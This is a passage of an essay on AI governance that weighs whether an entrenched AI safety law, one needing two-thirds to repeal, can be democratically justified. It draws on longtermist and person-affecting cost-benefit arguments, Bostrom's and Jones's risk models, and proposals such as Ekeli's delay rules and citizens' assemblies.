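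One such reason, given at the end of the comment, is that future people will probably know better than we do how to improve the long term, so a longtermist should want to leave important decisions to them. That is a good argument against a 90% threshold for safety protocols, whose technical details will soon be out of date. It is a weaker argument for letting a bare majority remove all protection against losing control, because people who had lost control could no longer act on what they knew.

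### Rival claims to speak for posterity

Even a proxy with the best motives has to decide what to ask for. González-Ricoy and Rey report that some theorists would reduce the guesswork by having proxies represent only interests that any future human can be expected to have, such as food and shelter, human rights, or the freedom to run their own lives. Almost everyone in the AI debate could accept that list, but they disagree about which policy serves those interests.

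Opponents of restraint can also argue on behalf of future generations. Faster AI could bring new medicines, cheap clean energy and greater wealth, and a rule that holds it back for five years would delay these benefits for everyone who comes after. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp remark that such optimists share longtermism's concern with the future. Their examples include the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI's contribution to climate solutions will far outweigh the energy it uses.

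The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed the argument from delay in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). He accepts that delay is a huge loss if technology would eventually let humanity settle other star systems, because vast numbers of people who could have lived never will. But those star systems will last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of that time, whereas extinction loses all that remains. If humanity has a billion good years ahead, ten million years is 1% of them, so it would be worth waiting that long to lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a clause that delayed all the benefits of AI by five years would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than five in a billion.

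This is a powerful argument, though the doubts about Greaves and MacAskill's estimate apply to it too. If other dangers are likely to end humanity within 3,000 years, a five-year delay uses up about one six-hundredth of the time left, and the clause has to lower the risk by roughly 0.17 percentage points to make up for it. The delay may still be worthwhile. More seriously, advanced AI might itself prevent disasters, for instance by helping to stop a pandemic. An opponent of the clause could then accept everything Bostrom says about the priority of survival and still argue that delay is riskier.

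At that point both sides are defending the survival of future generations and disagree about the facts. Neither side has a mandate from the unborn that could settle the disagreement. Bostrom offers reasons that any voter can examine, which is to his credit, but those reasons do not give anyone authority to act for the future people he counts.

Müller and Spielkamp reject both positions. They think longtermists gain an "illusion of neutrality" by concentrating on outcomes that everyone agrees are bad, such as extinction, and so avoid harder arguments about rights, dignity and who should bear the burdens. They also suggest, as a plausible possibility that needs empirical research, that human rights violations could erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats. If they are right, accountable institutions might do more for future people than a capability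 threshold would. At least three groups therefore advocate for future people without a mandate from them, and each has a different programme.

The legal scholar Stephen Humphreys, writing about climate change in *Against future generations*, would drop the appeal to posterity altogether. He argues that talk of future generations lets people accept a nominal responsibility for an abstract, unformed future while avoiding urgent, concrete responsibilities to those alive today. Emily Jones (2025) makes a related criticism of international environmental law in *No Future for Future Generations*, where she finds that only some humans are imagined as future generations.

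Both criticisms apply to AI, though not equally. A patient who dies while a safety rule delays a drug is the kind of person Humphreys fears people will forget. But the same patient could die in an AI catastrophe, so the clause does not simply sacrifice the living to the unborn. Jones's complaint is harder to answer, because legislators drafting the clause in Washington or Brussels would probably picture their own descendants, not those of people in poorer countries who might have gained most from cheap AI doctors and teachers.

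Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla reply in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023) that Humphreys takes too narrow a view. They draw on Indigenous law and on environmental judgments and practice to describe a broader and more varied tradition of thinking across generations. They believe this tradition has emancipatory power and could reshape international law around solidarity across time. Humphreys responded to them and to a separate reply by Peter Lawrence in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

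The three defenders make a good case that people can speak of duties to future generations without forgetting the living, but they do not show that anyone has a mandate to speak for those generations. To keep the discussion honest, they call for more collaboration between scholars, practitioners and frontline communities, which means that living people would check what anyone says on behalf of the unborn.

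### Courts and central banks

Democracies already give great power to people whom nobody elected. Judges strike down popular laws, and central bankers raise interest rates before elections. If these institutions are legitimate, the lack of an electoral mandate cannot by itself make a proxy illegitimate. Gregory and Maheshwari consider this point, citing the US Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve, and answer that democratic choice becomes impossible once a state creates enough such institutions to cover everything longtermists care about. This is a fair warning about a whole system of protected bodies, but a weaker objection to creating only one.

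Central banks do have an indirect mandate, because elected politicians choose their governors and set their goals. Congress could change the Federal Reserve's goals by ordinary statute. The European Central Bank's main goal is much better protected, because it is set in a treaty that the member states can amend only unanimously. In both cases the public can see within a year or two whether prices are rising too fast.

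Like a central bank, the regulator who approves safety cases under the example clause would have a narrow task and be chosen by elected politicians. The commissioners for future generations in Wales, Hungary and Israel were also chosen by living politicians. But nobody could judge the regulator by results as they can a central bank. Twenty years without a catastrophe might mean that the regulator had done well, or that the danger was never great. The regulator could still publish reasons and defend them before a committee, which would provide some accountability, though a weaker kind.

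Courts offer a closer comparison, because they enforce entrenched rules against current majorities. The Italian philosopher Alessandro Ferrara argues that a constitutional court represents the people across all its generations, while the legislature mainly represents those now alive. As Ballacci (2025) explains in *Representing the Future*, Ferrara trusts judges with this role because elected politicians belong to organised groups that may win votes or power from a ruling, whereas judges have only the same general interest in it as any other citizen. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron disagrees. He points out that judges too will have to live with the result, and thinks legislatures should have the final say on fundamental disagreements because they are far more representative of the living.

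Ballacci finds Ferrara's argument persuasive, but not completely, because Ferrara compares courts at their best with legislatures as they are. Waldron had already noticed this mistake in other defences of judicial review. Legislators, too, argue from principles that reach beyond the next election. This applies to the example clause, since a majority that votes for repeal may have thought about posterity as hard as the minority that blocks it.

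Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, rejects Ferrara's view more thoroughly. He argues that the dead should have no power over today's decisions, because those decisions cannot significantly affect them, and that the rulings of past supreme courts should have no more than "inspirational" authority over present ones. He allows that there may be a case for making constitutions somewhat rigid for the sake of later generations, but he thinks legitimacy does not require those generations to accept that rigidity. They might still follow an inherited amendment rule because stability is useful or because the rule is good.

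Courts can protect future interests without claiming a mandate from future generations. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court found that the country's climate law violated fundamental rights because the emissions it allowed until 2030 left too much of the burden of cutting them for later. The ruling protected the freedom of living complainants. In *Transforming the Rule of Law*, a study of climate and environmental lawsuits, Sulyok sees courts growing more willing to also protect future generations from arbitrary treatment by present decision-makers. These judges get their authority from constitutions and statutes that living people maintain.

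The legislators who could block repeal of the example clause are in the same position. Each of them represents voters, and the constitution lets any minority of more than a third block repeal, whatever its reasons. Their power does not depend on a mandate from the unborn, so the lack of one does not make the clause undemocratic. But they also cannot count the unborn as votes against the majority. When 60% of legislators want to repeal the clause, its defenders have to explain to living voters why an earlier legislature's rule should still prevail.

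## The view that the interests of living people are enough

An AI catastrophe would kill or disempower voters and their children, so voters have ordinary reasons of self-protection to restrict dangerous AI. A defender of the example clause can appeal to these reasons without claiming to represent future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue in detail that the US government should do much more to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter at all.

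### The cost-benefit calculation

American agencies already judge road-safety and pollution rules by putting a price on small changes in people's risk of death. They mostly infer the price from wages, because workers demand extra pay for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each give up $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used values from about $7 million to $16.5 million in 2021, and Shulman and Thornley use the lowest figure.

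Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on Toby Ord's estimates of the danger. Over the next century, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world population is below 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The average American therefore has roughly a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

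They then estimate that a programme of vaccine development, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To be cautious, they also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit, discounted at 7% a year, arrives only after ten years.

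The table applies the same method to the example clause, using invented figures for its effects. In this example, the clause lowers the risk by half a percentage point. It also leads companies to release useful systems later, which costs the country 1% of its output every year for ten years.

| | Shulman and Thornley's programme | Example clause |
|---|---|---|
| US population | 330 million | 330 million |
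| Fall in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| An American's chance of dying if it happens | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | 907,500 |
| Value placed on each life | $7 million | $7 million |
| Benefit after discounting | $646 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $2.8 trillion |

The programme comfortably passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the American life-years it saves would go to people already alive in 2025, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the programme's effect, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

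The clause passes the test by a smaller margin, and fails if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.43 points. Only about $10 billion of the programme's budget would go to AI, and that money would fund research and governance work without forbidding anything. The programme's wide margin is therefore no evidence that a rule holding back a whole industry would pass the same test.

The fall in risk is the weakest number in both columns. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by imagining an enormous set of worlds that match ours in everything we know, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, which seems fair, but the clause would have to prevent a catastrophe in more than four times as many. On the other hand, the method puts a monetary value only on deaths. A permanent loss of human control that left everyone alive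 would count for nothing in the table, though most people would presumably pay something to avoid it.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much a purely selfish population should spend on AI safety. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit deaths from COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction from AI, ten years away. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, people who cared only about their own lives should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade.

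Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The case for strict rules on behalf of living people likewise depends on whether the rules work.

### Near-term danger and children

Shulman and Thornley spread Ord's 10% risk from AI evenly over a century, which puts about one percentage point of it in the next decade. The clause would have to remove nearly half of that to break even. But their forecasts of AI progress are out of date. They cite a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2059. By late 2026 some forecasters expected very powerful AI within a few years. If most of Ord's 10% falls within the next ten years, the clause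 needs to remove only about a twentieth of it, and today's citizens would be the first victims of a failure.

A defender still has to explain why a rule that serves living voters needs protection from them. Shulman and Thornley offer part of an answer. People find it hard to grasp how likely or how large a global catastrophe is, and anyone who campaigns for safety bears much of the burden but receives a small part of the benefit. A majority could therefore repeal a rule that benefits its own members.

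Entrenchment also adds less protection over a short timescale. On the invented figures used earlier, the chance of repeal within ten parliaments is 89% if a bare majority can repeal the rule and 26% if repeal requires two-thirds. Within two parliaments, the chances are 36% and 6%. This difference is about half as large, but it still matters if one repeal could be fatal.

The case for protecting non-voters can rest on children, which avoids the difficulties that surround the unborn. Children already exist, a catastrophe would harm them, and they have no vote. Nobody has to guess at everything they want, because they can contradict adults who claim to speak for them and, within a few years, vote those adults out. A child born in 2026 will first vote in the 2040s in most countries, long after the forecasters expect the decisions to be made.

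The clause even gives some children a say. Repeal needs votes in two successive parliaments, so someone who is 15 at the first vote could take part in the election before the second. This supports the delay but does not explain why repeal should also need a two-thirds majority. Children's interests also differ from those of older people, because children have more years to lose than their grandparents and can wait longer for the benefits of safer AI.

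### Why Shulman and Thornley reject a strong longtermist policy

Shulman and Thornley call a policy strongly longtermist if it is based on the view that the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. That view would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To fund these measures, it would have to raise taxes and cut programmes such as Social Security. Very cautious regulation could also deprive living people of cures for their diseases. The example clause might or might not count as strongly longtermist, depending on where legislators set the capability level.

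Voters would not put up with this, so Shulman and Thornley call it "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. Entrenchment complicates this definition, because a legislature might adopt a very strict AI rule while voters were frightened, and a third of later legislators could then keep it in place after most voters had turned against it. Shulman and Thornley do not discuss this possibility, but their reasoning counts against entrenching such a rule. They think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and they warn that people may shut longtermists out of politics altogether if they fear that longtermists would use unaccountable power to burden them.

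They propose instead that longtermists publicly commit to policies that pass a cost-benefit test. They would write the test into executive orders and regulatory statutes, which later governments can change in the usual way.

They also argue that future people would lose little under this compromise, because each safety measure reduces the benefit of adding others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Halving either chance lowers it to 0.5%, but halving the other as well removes only another 0.25 percentage points. Once a government has bought the measures that pass the test, the expensive ones that remain reduce the risk by much less.

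This is convincing for pandemics, where several partly effective measures already exist, but less so for AI if nobody has found a reliable way to control the most capable systems. Research grants might then achieve little, and most of the reduction in risk might come from a costly ban on release.

Shulman and Thornley accept one larger gap between the two policies, over "pure longtermist goods," which do little for living people but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save only a small portion of the people now alive, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Citizens may still be willing to pay for it out of concern for the future, and a government should then count that willingness like any other preference. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify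 $1.65 billion of annual spending. The government would take account of future people's interests through the preferences of living citizens, without needing a proxy to represent them.

### Living people who might want faster AI

All of this assumes that living people want caution. Nick Bostrom, whose "Astronomical Waste" defended very long delays for the sake of future people, has since asked what existing people should want. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of existing people. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and 170,000 people currently die each day.

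His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

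(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below about 97%, mostly because of the 1,400 years. In a more modest case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where medicine adds only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

In the modest case, the acceptable risk also depends heavily on age. By the same formula, a person with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80% in exchange for 20 more years, but a child with 70 years left should accept no more than 22%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving priority to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, would make the best launch date earlier. He considers the objection that old people care about their grandchildren, and replies that young people also care about their grandparents, so the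 two may roughly cancel out.

A government could also delay the launch, so Bostrom considers a case in which safety research lowers the risk each year while about 2.5% of people die annually of ordinary causes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. Discounting later years of life at 3% a year lengthens these waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. When safety progress is very slow, it is often best to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

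Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. In an online reply to a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered, though it may be one part of a better view. But if living people's interests are supposed to be enough, his numbers are a serious problem for the example clause.

He advises moving quickly towards a capable system and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the real system to test. This fits the clause's requirement for a safety case before release, but perhaps not its requirement for one before training. He thinks a rule that permits deployment once a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than a moratorium, but doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough. He also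 fears that a short pause could become a permanent ban, which a two-thirds repeal requirement would make more likely.

Some people who should find Bostrom's arithmetic attractive are repelled by it. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Haggstrom is 58, so he probably has fewer years left than the average person in the model, but he worries about dying in an AI apocalypse before reaching 65. Bostrom allows that people may disagree with his factual assumptions or care about more than their own lifespans. A majority of older voters might therefore keep a rule that, according to the model, they should repeal.

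### Jones on growth and longer lives

Charles Jones examined a similar gamble earlier, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He asked what one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. His model adds up the welfare of both living and future people, but discounts the future.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that welfare never exceeds a fixed limit. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

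| Value of γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Wealth alone does not justify much risk unless γ is close to 1. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify at most a 7.1% risk of extinction. Longer life can justify more risk because it is the same kind of good as the life that people stand to lose. If AI halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, a planner with a γ of 2 would accept a 29% chance of extinction. Poorer people should accept more risk for growth, since they gain most from extra consumption.

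Jones also finds that concern for the future does not always favour caution. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, giving more weight to later people lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. In that case, a representative of future generations might vote to launch the AI.

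That result assumes that the only choice is between launching now and never launching. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. If later generations would get the longer lives anyway once AI was safer, an early launch would put their existence at risk and give them almost nothing in return. But people who will die during the wait could get longer lives only from an early launch.

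### When present and future interests diverge

The interests of living and future people therefore conflict most clearly over delay. In Bostrom's example with a 20% starting risk, living people do best by launching after eight months, when the risk is still nearly 19%. Waiting another ten years would cut it to about 6.5%, but around 22% of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. On his assumptions, the longer wait would be worse for living people but much better for people born in later centuries, who lose very little if the benefits start ten years later. Binder (2021) described the problem early on, warning in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

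The conflict between the interests of living and future people disappears when safety requires little sacrifice or improves quickly. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, living people should wait more than two and a half years for their own sake, by which time the risk has fallen below 4%. The conflict also shrinks if superintelligence does little to extend life, since living people then have less to gain from moving quickly.

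Future people also have a separate interest in measures that pay off too slowly, or help too few living people, to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. When Jones's spending model gives weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the share of simulations in which the best level is zero falls from 33% to 15%. In roughly a sixth of the simulations, spending is justified only if future people are counted. In about two-thirds, living people's interests already justify some spending, and counting future people only raises the amount.

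Loss of control could divide living people from future generations more sharply than extinction would. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so living people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment than of death. A person of 80 who would otherwise die within a few years might reasonably prefer a longer, comfortable life under AI systems that nobody can correct. Later generations would live under those systems from birth, without gaining the extra years that made the choice attractive to that person.

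This matters most when a majority wants to repeal the example clause. If the majority has misjudged the danger to itself, a defender of the clause can appeal to the interests of living people, including the voters on the losing side and their children. But a majority might understand the risk well and still prefer to take it, because many of its members are old or ill. In that case, only the interests of children and future people could justify blocking the repeal. Shulman and Thornley would try to persuade that majority to care more about the future, but would let it decide.

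## The view that proxies should delay and question, not veto

A legislature can leave the final decision on AI safety law to the majority but require that majority to wait and explain itself first. Defenders of this middle position think living people owe future people a hearing and time for reflection before making a decision that could ruin those people's lives, but they do not think a proxy should make that decision. The proxy's lack of a mandate troubles them less than it troubles defenders of a veto, because a proxy who can only speak or delay cannot permanently overrule anyone.

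### An ombudsman without power to compel

The mildest proposal is for an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies and reports on them. Beckman and Uggla argue that an ombudsman for future generations does not need the power to sanction or compel. Parliaments and governments would more readily accept an office without those powers, and it would fit several conceptions of democratic legitimacy, so nobody would have to settle which is right before creating it.

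A government could ignore such an office. Beckman and Uggla reply that ombudsmen in other fields have made a political difference without formal powers. In *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, the political scientist Graham Smith (2019) quotes their explanation that some ombudsmen became effective defenders of citizens' rights, even where the post may have begun mainly as a symbol, because the role is flexible and its holder represents citizens. This second advantage is harder to reproduce in an office for future generations, because an ordinary ombudsman has living complainants who can talk to journalists and vote, whereas one who acts for the unborn has to find living allies.

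Requiring the government to reply would make the office harder to ignore. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, describes a Belgian council on sustainable development whose recommendations the government may reject only if it states its reasons. Under a similar rule, a government that wanted to repeal the example clause would have to explain in writing what would then stop a developer from releasing a system that had failed its safety case. It could give a poor answer and repeal the clause anyway, but journalists and opponents could quote that answer at the next election.

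### Reserved seats and a nine-year council

Other proposals give representatives of future people a place in the legislature. Dobson would have a proxy electorate of environmental groups fill reserved seats. Critics complain that its members would have two votes each, and Dobson replies that they could give up their ordinary vote. That would not answer Ekeli's objection that the scheme decides in advance who may speak for future people, when citizens reasonably disagree about this. The problem would be worse with AI, because campaigners for slower and for faster AI both claim that future people would agree with them.

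Ekeli's own 2005 scheme would give every citizen a second vote and reserve perhaps 5% of seats for parties founded to protect future generations. He now thinks its main weakness is that it might not be effective, because voters and the people they elect might not think much about the future when they vote. Five seats in a legislature of 100 would also change few results. If those five members would otherwise have split three to two in favour of a repeal, and all five now oppose it, a repeal that had 55 votes would still pass with 52.

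Tine Stein, a German political scientist, would instead set up an ecological council alongside the elected chamber. The legislature would elect the council's members for a single nine-year term, so they would have no need to court voters. The council could recommend changes to a bill and delay it, much as the British House of Lords can. Ekeli thinks the delay could be useful but notes that Stein does not specify how long it may last. He also doubts that the council would be independent, because parties would try to elect their own supporters to it, and would try harder if it could delay bills for longer.

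### Ekeli's two submajority rules

Ekeli's later proposal gives the power of delay to legislators whom voters have already elected. Its two submajority rules let a minority of a set size trigger a procedure regardless of how the other members vote. Under these rules, 34 members out of 100 can influence only when and how the majority decides, whereas the example clause lets them keep a law in force indefinitely.

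One rule lets at least a third of legislators postpone the final vote on a bill until after the next election. The other lets them demand a referendum. It would take place at least a year later, to give voters time to inform themselves, but no more than about two years later, so that the process does not drag on. Both rules work in the same way:

1. The minority presents a prima facie case that the bill could seriously harm later generations or put them at serious risk. A prima facie case is one strong enough to need an answer, though it may turn out to be wrong.
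2. The burden of proof then shifts to the legislators who reject the minority's account of the harm.
3. Members who want to prevent the delay or referendum, for instance 10% of the legislature, can take the dispute to a constitutional or supreme court. The court can cancel the procedure if it finds the minority's case unconvincing.
4. Otherwise the bill waits, and then a simple majority of the new legislature, or of the voters, decides.

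The shift in the burden of proof gives the minority an advantage, which Ekeli defends as a precaution. He thinks extra deliberation is justified when a third of legislators sincerely believe that a bill threatens the vital needs of people who cannot speak for themselves, and nobody can be sure who is right. He does not claim that the minority knows more about the future, and he adds that some in the majority may agree that the bill is dangerous but still want to pass it.

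Much of the benefit could come before anyone invoked the rules. Delay is a burden on a government, so ministers would have reason to draft bills the minority could accept. Even insincere concern for posterity might help. Ekeli borrows the political theorist Jon Elster's phrase "civilizing force of hypocrisy" for the way people who must argue in public drop openly selfish proposals, and may come to believe what they first said for show. All this assumes debate can change what people want. A selfish majority with fixed preferences will wait and then vote the minority down. Ekeli leaves open how far his rules would change votes.

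### A repeal in a 100-seat legislature

Suppose 55 members of a 100-seat legislature want to repeal an ordinary statute that forbids the release of powerful AI systems without a safety case. Elections take place every four years, and the last was a year ago. Of the other 45 members, 34 invoke the delay rule.

The 34 present the safety cases that the regulator has rejected and expert testimony about the harm those systems could have done. Ten supporters of repeal argue in court that the testimony is guesswork, but the court lets the delay stand, so the statute stays in force for another three years. In the next legislature, 51 members can pass the repeal, whereas under the example clause even 66 could not.

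If the 34 asked for a referendum instead, voters would decide within two years and on AI alone, whereas in a general election they would also be thinking about taxes and hospitals. Which rule delays a repeal longer depends on when the next election is due. Three months before an election, the delay rule would hold up a repeal for three months and the referendum for at least a year. The constitution would also have to specify whether a minority may use both rules on the same bill, since together they could delay a repeal by up to six years.

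The table shows how the same repeal would fare under each proposal.

| Proposal | Who acts for future people | Result of a repeal backed by 55 members |
|---|---|---|
| Beckman and Uggla's ombudsman | An official | Passes, perhaps after public criticism |
| Dobson's reserved seats | Members elected by environmental groups | Passes unless the reserved seats change the majority |
| Ekeli's second vote | Members elected by all voters | Probably passes, with a smaller majority |
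| Stein's council | Members elected by the legislature | Waits, if the council's remit covers AI |
| Ekeli's delay rule | Any third of legislators | Waits for an election, then needs a simple majority |
| Ekeli's referendum rule | Any third of legislators | Goes to the voters after one to two years |
| The example clause | Any minority of more than a third | Fails |

### The same rule against a new safety law

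Suppose the country has no AI safety law, 55 members want to pass one, and 34 invoke the delay rule against it, arguing that it would harm later generations by holding back new medicines and cheap clean energy. A court might well accept this as a prima facie case. The 55 would then have to show that the law would not seriously harm posterity. If the last election was recent, developers could go on for almost four years releasing systems without a safety case.

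Ekeli anticipates such disputes. In his example, a majority wants more nuclear power to cut carbon emissions, while a minority fears that it would endanger later generations. He does not think this is a serious problem, because his rules only prolong a debate worth having. But power stations keep burning coal during the debate, just as AI companies would keep releasing systems. The rules apply only to new bills, so they always favour existing law. This helps future people when a bill would endanger them, but it hurts them by delaying bills that would remove a danger.

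### Precedents in Finland and Denmark

For most of the twentieth century, Finland had a rule much like Ekeli's delay rule. Originally, a third of parliament could hold a bill over until after an election, a right that is the subject of the Finnish study *Lakiehdotuksen lepäämään jättäminen*. The delay was shorter by the time parliament abolished the rule in 1992, as *From Qualified Majority to Simple Majority* (Mattila 1997) describes. Under the later version, if 67 of the 200 members objected, a bill had to wait until the annual session after next, and it became law only if parliament then passed it unchanged.

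Minorities in Finland's parliament delayed an average of only 1.5 bills a year between 1917 and 1986. The power to delay had a much larger effect than this suggests, because governments negotiated every controversial bill with the opposition beforehand and usually withheld or withdrew the bill if the talks failed. Mattila concludes that a united opposition could in practice veto all government legislation. Ekeli says that his rules would slow a majority down without blocking it, and he counts the incentive to negotiate as one of their benefits, but in Finland that incentive turned the power to delay into something close to a veto.

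The Finnish rule was adopted to protect the constitution from a socialist takeover, but in the early 1990s left-wing parties used it to stop cuts to welfare spending. It covered almost any ordinary bill, whereas a minority using Ekeli's rules would need a plausible case about harm to posterity. He also expects voters to punish legislators who openly abuse his rules. That might deter a minority from using them against an unrelated tax bill, but not against an AI bill, because either side can make a plausible case about harm to posterity.

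Denmark has a version of the referendum rule. Under its constitution, available in English as the Constitute Project's *Denmark 1953* (1953), a third of the members of parliament can demand a referendum on a newly passed bill, unless it concerns taxes, the budget or a few other subjects. The vote takes place 12 to 18 weekdays after the bill is published, far sooner than Ekeli would allow. Opponents defeat the bill if they win a majority of the votes cast and make up at least 30% of everyone entitled to vote. At 50% turnout, they therefore need 60% of the votes.

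In an emergency, a Danish bill can take effect at once and lapse later if voters reject it. A similar provision could prevent delays to AI safety laws by letting new ones apply immediately, subject to a later vote, while repeals would have to wait. This unequal treatment seems justified because voters can cancel an unnecessary safety law but may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous system. The constitution would have to state the difference, since the Danish provision does not distinguish between adopting protections and removing them.

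### Citizens' assemblies

A delay does little good if nobody uses the time to think. Smith wants an independent office for future generations to involve ordinary citizens in that thinking. A single commissioner has a limited view of the future, and later generations will have conflicting interests. Such an office also has few allies, because the people it serves do not exist yet. Involving many kinds of citizens would broaden its judgement and might win it supporters.

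Smith admits that this sounds odd, because public impatience is one of the usual explanations for short-sighted politics. He replies that people judge differently when they have time and information and are explicitly asked to consider the long term. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members at random, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, gender and education. Random selection makes it harder for wealthy interests to influence who takes part. The members question experts and campaigners, discuss the issue with facilitators, and make recommendations.

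Smith (2015), in *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations*, suggests that such a group could judge complaints that a policy harms future people. It could do the same during one of Ekeli's delays, hearing from both the 34 and the 55 and publishing a verdict on the alleged harm before the election. Judges would then have less to decide, and voters would hear from people who aren't seeking re-election.

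Governments have already tried parts of this. Some Polish mayors have promised to carry out any proposal that more than 80% of an assembly supports, while deciding for themselves when support is between 50% and 80%. A mayor's promise is very different from a national vote on AI, however. The Danish Board of Technology has asked panels of citizens to assess new technologies. The Citizens Council that advised NICE, the British body that assesses medical treatments, is a less encouraging example. Smith reports that it had limited influence and too little time and money for detailed analysis. He thinks the evidence suggests that assemblies look further ahead than ordinary political institutions, but he wants more systematic research.

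Smith's *Democratising Democracy for Future Generations* calls the usual remedies for short-termism, including constitutional clauses and independent commissioners, elitist because they assume that the public must be protected from itself. The criticism fits the example clause, whose two-thirds requirement exists because its drafters do not trust later majorities. But an assembly chosen by lot has no mandate from future people either, so its power needs a separate justification. *Guardians of the Future*, a report by the British think tank Green House, proposes giving citizens chosen by lot a veto over legislation. Smith's *lets talk about future* describes an imagined future in which people are still arguing about whether such an assembly's decisions should be binding.

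### The trade-off between legitimacy and effectiveness

All these designs face a dilemma that Otten describes in *Strong External Representation of Future Generations*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. An institution for future generations becomes more effective but less legitimate as it gains political power, so a legislature has to prioritize one or the other.

Otten denies that power makes an institution representing future people illegitimate. He argues that leading theories of who belongs in a democracy, including the all-affected principle, require a representative of future people who can veto harmful laws. That argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a proxy needs a mandate. Beckman and Uggla question whether an institution without formal power must be ineffective, since they think their ombudsman could be effective without it. In *Four Branches Model of Government*,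 Tremmel (2021) proposes a different kind of power, under which offices for future generations could introduce bills but not delay or prevent them. Such an office could propose an AI safety law but could not obstruct one or delay its repeal.

Legislatures have mostly chosen weak bodies. Rose identified 25 official proxies for future generations in liberal democracies, and only four had any power to force a government or parliament to respond to them. The two with the most powers, in Hungary and Israel, did not last.

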